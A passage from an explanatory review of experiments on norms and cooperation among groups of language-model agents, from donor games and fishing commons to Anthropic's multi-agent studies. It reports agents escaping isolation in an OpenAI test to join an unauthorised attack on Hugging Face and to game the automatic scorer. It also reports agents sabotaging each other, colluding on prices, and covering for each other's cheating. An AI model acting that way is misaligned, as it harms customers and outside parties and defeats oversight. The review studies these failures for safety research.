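Results differed widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became more generous over the generations and ended with an average of several thousand units per agent. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups ended with a few hundred and showed no steady improvement. GPT-4o groups started with little cooperation and became less cooperative. Claude's results also varied between runs. In the three runs that went well, agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their units in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity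 to succeed, but five runs are too few to establish this.

Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. Under one from the first generation, an agent starts by giving 40 per cent and then copies the average of recent donations, within limits. Under one from the tenth, it starts with 62 per cent, weights the last three donations differently and gives extra in the final 14 per cent of rounds. But the agents didn't know how long the game would last, so this last instruction never took effect.

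The rise in generosity may have come from generous agents doing better and passing on their strategies, or from Claude making strategies more generous whenever it rewrote them. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If rewriting was the cause, the generosity came from the model's existing tendencies, and the group's experience mattered little. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need a comparison group in which success doesn't affect which agents survive.

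Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, which used a different task. Groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced the prompts of agents that went bankrupt. When the market penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. When the researchers removed and copied agents at random, it still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs, this second increase could be due to chance. If it is real, rewriting alone would explain about half of the improvement in the first market, and it might also explain some of Claude's growing generosity.

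### Fair and unfair punishment

A rule of giving only to the generous can end up penalizing the people who enforce it. Suppose Bob gives nothing to Carol, so Ann gives nothing to Bob. If the others treat Ann as selfish, she loses by punishing Bob, and people like him do well. Vallinder and Hughes note that theorists have found eight kinds of norm that can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. Under all eight, a person with a good reputation can refuse to help someone with a bad one and still keep their good reputation.

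Donors in the experiment could see up to three steps back along the chain of donations, which is enough to tell whether an agent had refused to donate out of selfishness or to punish someone else. When Vallinder and Hughes limited donors to one step, Claude's groups became less cooperative. But in the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes said that in preliminary experiments Claude seemed to punish both kinds of refusal equally. The longer record may have helped only by showing how generous the group was in general. If Claude's agents were repeating what researchers know about reputation, they rewarded generosity but left out an essential part, the distinction that would have protected agents who enforced the rule.

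Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to make the recipient lose twice as many. Gemini agents did this in 14.3 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in only 0.06 per cent and became somewhat richer, although their results again varied widely between runs.

Punishment can also support a bad norm. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and others, who prompted agents to be highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating. This looks more like forming a norm than repeating a learned one, since the same instructions led to opposite norms in different runs.

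The donor-game results are now historical, because all three models tested are long out of date. Pilgrim and colleagues used a newer model but a different task. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a similar donation game but adds public gossip about agents' past behavior. Neither study shows whether current models would behave as the original three did.

### Voting on rules for a lake

In the donor game, the prompt includes the rule that donations double and an instruction to maximise units. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a fishing game without such explanations. Unlike in GovSim, the agents have to work out from experience how fishing affects the stock. They decide how hard to fish, see how some others have done and may give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. Each agent then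 proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes on which to adopt. An agent that runs out of food starves, so fishing too little is also dangerous.

The researchers gave each agent a norm at the start, in a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition.

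Voting helped groups last longer. Groups that could neither vote nor see each other's results lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only see results and 27.1 for groups that could only vote. One likely reason seeing results helped less is that agents may copy whoever is catching the most, even if the stock is shrinking. An agreed rule therefore affected behaviour in a way that an individual agent's knowledge of fishing did not.

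But the choice of model influenced the outcome more than the starting norms did. In a lake where fish reproduced quickly, the model explained 28 per cent of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the mix of starting norms explained 2 per cent. Agents built on models from the same company also tended to end up with similar norms. This suggests that much of what looked like a group's own norm came from the model's training.

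Some groups changed their rules more than others. DeepSeek-R1 groups adjusted their fishing targets as they learned about the lake and often survived to the limit. GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs and lasted about 30 rounds. Some smaller models with altruistic starting norms fished so little that they starved while the lake still had plenty of fish. This could happen if agents followed a familiar rule without checking whether it suited the situation.

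A model can also recognise overfishing when the payoffs are hidden, because it is one of the most familiar examples of a social dilemma. The experiment gives good evidence that groups can choose and revise rules, but little evidence that they can invent them.

### Rules that no model has read

Researchers can avoid the problem of famous games by making up a rule that can't be in the training text, much as Köster and colleagues made up a "silly rule" for reinforcement learners. Two recent studies test whether language models can learn such rules.

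In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joins a group of agents that debate questions. The others share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden norm, so the newcomer answers more accurately if it works out the norm. Models worked it out only when the researchers gave them an explicit method for reasoning about norms. The agents that were better at following the norm also copied more unnecessary behaviour, even when they were penalised for it.

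*NormGym* (2026) tests agents in communities with unfamiliar norms. The agents learned from their own violations but not from seeing others obey or break the rules. Further training did little to change this. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian agents, by contrast, learned most of a group's rules by watching, though they started with a list of possible rules.

In both studies, the researchers invented the rule, so neither shows whether a group of models could invent one. But a new rule lasts only if newcomers can learn it. If each newcomer has to break an unfamiliar rule to discover it, that rule will be much harder for the group to keep than one every model already knows.

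### Groups made of copies

The naming game, the donor game and Flint and colleagues' simulations all used groups of agents that ran on the same model. Such agents can agree without influencing each other, as they did on the letter A. They also share the same slight biases, which might cancel out in a mixed group but here push every agent in the same direction. When Flint and colleagues' agents chose between "her" and "his", groups running on two of the four models settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. These results don't show which word a mixed group would choose.

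There is little evidence from groups that mix models. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Vallinder described one version of the donor game that began with four agents from each of the three models. This mixed group did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and its cooperation declined a little over time. Vallinder attributed this to GPT-4o agents first benefiting from the others' generosity, after which the others became less generous. Claude's growing cooperation may therefore have depended on every agent being Claude. Similarly, Huynh and colleagues found that a single different model made a reliable group miss its target in most games.

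### People inherit norms too

The strongest reply to the objection that language models only repeat learned norms is that people also learn most of their norms, such as queuing, from others. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research suggesting that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games, which they call a human form of data leakage. If knowing a rule beforehand meant that a group couldn't form a norm, hardly any human group could be said to form one.

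This reply is convincing about the origin of a rule, but people also enforce the norms they inherit. A child who learns to queue by imitation can still expect complaints for pushing in, and those complaints help keep the norm going. The model in the conformity experiment had learned from people who faced such pressure, but it faced none itself. Anagnou and Salge therefore ask whether the agents uphold the rule among themselves, wherever it came from.

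Language models seem to have tendencies that a group could use to uphold a rule. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 experiment by Bito and others in which models voted on questions with no correct answer after hearing invented colleagues argue for the other side. Five of the six models acted as if other people's opinions mattered to them, conforming more under social pressure, such as when the ballot showed the voter's name or the vote would count in a performance review.

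The next step would be to put such models in a real group whose members can reward or punish dissent, then take that power away. If the agents conformed just as much without it, and just as much with invented colleagues, the real group would have had no effect on their conformity. If they conformed more when others could punish them, and different groups came to enforce different opinions, the agents would be upholding norms of their own, even if every opinion came from human text. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with the same model before and after fine-tuning to see which stage of training produced the tendency to conform, a comparison that is impossible with people.

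## What each kind of experiment shows about people and deployed agents

Suppose a group of language models punishes queue-jumpers because every model in it has read about queuing. A sociologist learns little from this about how people came to queue, but a company that plans to run a thousand copies of the model learns something useful about its product. So the value of an experiment depends on whether researchers want to learn about people or about deployed agents.

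### From simulated people to real ones

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who built Concordia, treat a causal effect found in a simulation as a prediction that the same effect occurs among people. They propose ranking the evidence for such predictions from weakest to strongest, as medical researchers do. The weakest is agreement with existing theory, followed by observational data, controlled experiments, and finally evidence that an intervention works in real life.

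Suppose simulated lobster fishers catch less after their neighbours rebuke them in public. Theories of norms already predict this, which is weak evidence that real fishers would do the same. Records showing that harbours with public rebukes have more lobsters would be stronger evidence, although plentiful lobsters might also make people more willing to follow the rules. An experiment with people playing the fishers would rule out that explanation, and a trial in real harbours would be stronger still. A researcher choosing an idea for a pilot study needs less evidence than a government that wants to change its fishing laws.

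In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that the new field's highest priority was to find out when simulated results carry over to people, and that researchers had not agreed on a standard. Comparisons with people have since given mixed results. Calibrated models matched average human cooperation across a range of games, but other models differed from people in how many dissenters it took to overturn a convention and in how much the risk of a catastrophe affected their contributions, which are the kinds of quantities a policymaker would want to know.

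Most grid-world results about norms and motives have even less support from human data. Hughes and colleagues, for example, tuned their agents' guilt and envy to work well in their games, so the results don't show whether such motives sustain cooperation in a fishing village. The agents also learned by making millions of random moves, which is not how people learn to fish.

### One economy built with both methods

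If reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents gave the same answer to a social question, researchers could be more confident that the answer didn't depend on how the agents worked. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) compares the two methods in similar economies where agents could build houses, trade them or trade their building skill. The first economy extended the AI-Economist, a simulation in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income while a central planner sets taxes. The agents and the planner learn by reinforcement. The second used Concordia, with language-model agents and a game master in place of the planner.

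Dizaji compared three systems of government, from individualist ("Full-Libertarian") to collectivist ("Full-Utilitarian"). In the middle system, which Dizaji likens to present-day democracies, the agents vote and the government carries out the result. The reinforcement learners' ratio of building to trading was highest under this system. The language-model agents built more houses and traded more skill under the collectivist system when the game master's aim was equality, and under the individualist system when the aim was productivity.

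These results differ but may not conflict, because Dizaji compared ratios in the first economy and amounts in the second. If agents build 10 houses and trade 2 under one system, and build 20 and trade 10 under another, the second system has more building but a lower ratio of building to trading. The two economies also differed in how the agents made decisions and how the government worked, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and says its findings need further evaluation. Three earlier economies that Dizaji built with reinforcement learning also need testing against real data.

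### What researchers can control

Researchers can retrain reinforcement-learning agents from scratch with one reward changed, which makes it easier to trace the agents' behaviour to its cause. They can't do this with a language model they only access through an API. Payoffs also directly affect what reinforcement-learning agents learn, rather than being described in a prompt. But the method is hard to extend to large groups. Dizaji lists scaling to many agents among its main difficulties, and the AI-Economist has only two to ten agents besides the planner.

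Both methods are sensitive to details that have no clear counterpart in people. GPT-4's readiness to forgive depended on one sentence in the prompt, and whether M-FOS exploited LOLA depended on the training algorithm. Researchers should therefore check that a result holds when such details change before drawing conclusions about people from it.

Reinforcement learning experiments should be easier to repeat, because researchers can publish the game, the code and the trained agents. They don't always do so, and Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct COALA-PG. Concordia needs a language model, which researchers often rent from a company. Once the company withdraws or changes that model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, and the 2024 Concordia contest used one.

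Reinforcement learners need long training, but small trained networks take little compute to run. Language-model agents need no new training, but researchers pay for the text that every agent reads and writes. The bill is small for a few rounds of a donor game and large for dozens of agents working for hours. Language models also make it easier for people to join an experiment, as Hughes pointed out.

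### Groups of Claude agents at work

An experiment on a language model that companies already deploy doesn't require generalizing from models to people, but the test may still not resemble the work the agents will do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) studied groups of Claude agents on much more realistic tasks than matrix games.

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. A group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw for the group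 and 310,000 for the independent agents. But the independent agents had been told to look in the main code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient within the main code, so much of the group's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to search.

These agents could work well even if a colleague missed something. Building a computer game together was harder, because each agent's code had to fit the others'. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that ended up in the shared program, and how much the agents worked on the same files. For each file, the second measure takes the share of code that other agents wrote. It then averages over files, giving more weight to those where the agent wrote more of the code. An agent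 that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

which means that it worked mostly alone.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but got in each other's way. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high completion rate while also sharing a good deal of work. If Anthropic had measured only completed changes, agents that avoided each other would have looked like good collaborators. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

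Many failures happened because the agents were similar. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate line of work the same name. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, a commons dilemma like Harvest, they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time.

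Groups also failed to pool what they knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private information favouring the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another experiment, copies of a model received incompatible instructions for the same software. They often assumed the others were hostile and sabotaged one another's work, though Mythos 5 agents almost always reached a truce.

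Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than those in these experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to mixed groups. But a company that runs many copies of one model on similar tasks creates much the same conditions, and is likely to see some of the same failures.

### Agents that gave up their own task

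Some evidence about deployed models comes from unplanned events. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

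Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of flaws in the test, so they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. Sometimes an agent had to risk its own score or end its own run to test an idea, and the others benefited from the result. Some agents volunteered to do this. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. METR did not notice any agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

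Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances of success. This makes their sacrifices less surprising, even though selfish agents in Cleanup never learned to do unrewarded work for the group. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of success, and giving it up would raise the chances of 100 others by 1 percentage point each. The agent loses 0.02 expected successes and the others gain 1, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values their success at least a fiftieth as much as its own. With a 90 per cent chance, it would need to value their success almost as much as its own. Another agent, which still had a good chance of success, cancelled a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high.

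i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), a report from November, gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the agents too agreeable to resist pressure, they may have absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human text, or they may have learned from a reward shared by a group.

The LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that a shared reward explains the agents' sacrifices. It quotes OpenAI's statement that some agents had found unplanned ways to collaborate during training, which the company attributed to multi-agent training. The explanation is plausible because models that Piche and colleagues trained on a joint reward stayed generous even towards a greedy stranger. But OpenAI was explaining why agents sought each other out, and didn't say whether they shared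 a reward. A commenter on the post suggests that agents may simply have learned to follow instructions they find in their surroundings. If so, their sacrifices should depend on who gives the order and how insistently, whereas agents trained on a group reward should respond to how much the group would gain. METR's account contains examples of both patterns.

Separating the explanations would require training the same model once with individual rewards and once with shared ones, then repeating the test. Researchers who train small agents from scratch do this routinely, but only OpenAI could do it with this model. METR's evidence also has gaps, because its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running models, so most research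 groups could not afford even to analyze such an event.

### When cooperation is the problem

The agents in the OpenAI incident cooperated well, which made them more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists collusion of this kind as one of three ways in which groups of agents fail. The other two are miscoordination, as when Anthropic's agents blocked each other's code, and conflict, as when they sabotaged each other over incompatible instructions.

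Price-fixing is the standard example of collusion. Suppose four shops buy the same product for $10 and sell it to 100 customers, who always choose the cheapest shop. If all four charge $14, each sells 25 units and makes a $100 profit. A shop that cuts its price to $13 gets every customer and makes $300, until the others cut theirs too. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about $10 and nobody makes a profit. Among the shops, this is a social dilemma in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection, but the customers want the shops to defect because they then pay less.

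Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion, because competing shops also end up at the same price, so the test is whether the price stays well above cost. Copies of one model might even settle on the same high price without any agreement, just as 18 agents had picked the same name, and a regulator looking for secret messages would find none.

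Whether a high rate of cooperation is good therefore depends on who it harms. Sellers who cooperate with each other hurt customers, and agents that cover for each other's cheating hurt whoever relies on their work. In such cases, it is better for some agents to break ranks. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that about a quarter did so when cheating spread through a group of 100 Gemini agents.

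### Whether to run another prisoner's dilemma

Some cooperative AI researchers argue that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models will teach little about how deployed agents will behave. Simple games leave out most of what matters in real interactions. In complicated games, it is hard to tell a lack of cooperation from a lack of ability, as with the GovSim agents that couldn't work out a sustainable catch. Small changes in wording can alter the result, models' training data includes text about the famous games, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

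A further objection is that an agent that is poor at pursuing any goal may cooperate only because it hasn't found a way to take advantage of its partner. Its good record would then not show that a more capable successor would also cooperate.

These critics propose measuring the properties that make cooperation more or less likely, such as whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, can predict how others will react, makes threats, or harms others just to come out ahead. Researchers would first find out how a property affects group outcomes, then test whether a given model has it. For example, they could test promise-keeping in a delivery contract, a shared calendar and a software project, so that the result wouldn't depend on one famous game or a particular wording.

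In one such test from Anthropic, an agent had to make decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could find the liar by comparing the reports, and newer models did better. The job-candidate experiment required almost the opposite, because the group had to believe a single member whose information contradicted the apparent consensus. A model trained only to be more suspicious might do better on the first test and worse on the second, so separate scores for each property may not predict how a group will perform.

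The best reply to the critics is that some failures can't be found in any single agent. An agent does nothing wrong by picking an obvious name for its work, but it causes problems when 17 others pick the same name. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from real incidents that individually safe agents often don't make a safe group.

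Unlike realistic tasks, simple games let researchers calculate the best reply and change one rule at a time, as in CoopEval. The complaint that agents can't pursue goals is also somewhat weaker now that GPT-5.6 Sol has followed the payoffs closely in Malenfant's game. The critics would still use simulations to check whether measured properties predict what groups do. Their argument is strong against studies that only report how often copies of a model cooperate, but much weaker against experiments that change the partner, the payoffs or the rules to test a specific explanation.

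### What funders now ask for

Funders have moved towards studying whole populations of agents. In *New Report*, its announcement of the 2025 risk report, the Cooperative AI Foundation criticised developers for still building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems would soon interact. The risk report lists seven factors that make failures more likely, including unequal information, difficulty in making binding commitments, and selection pressures, which favour some kinds of agent over others. The Foundation also wants to fund work on failures that many agents share because they are alike or have learned from data that other agents produced.

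On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org announced a call for research worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities:

- realistic, reproducible test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated work across several organisations;
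- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain new abilities and why they become unstable;
- the systems agents need for proving their identity, building a reputation and making commitments;
- ways to monitor large populations of deployed agents and limit the harm they do together.

The fuller text of the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, says that most groups of agents today work for one owner, and asks for research on the mixed-motive case of agents with different owners. Projects can last one or two years and receive up to $1 million. For-profit companies can't lead them, and applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway.

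The first priority is experiments that other researchers can rerun and that resemble real deployments, a combination that has been rare so far. Other researchers can rerun a game like Harvest, but it looks nothing like a marketplace full of purchasing agents. The OpenAI incident involved real software and more than a thousand agents, but no outside researcher can run it again with a different reward.
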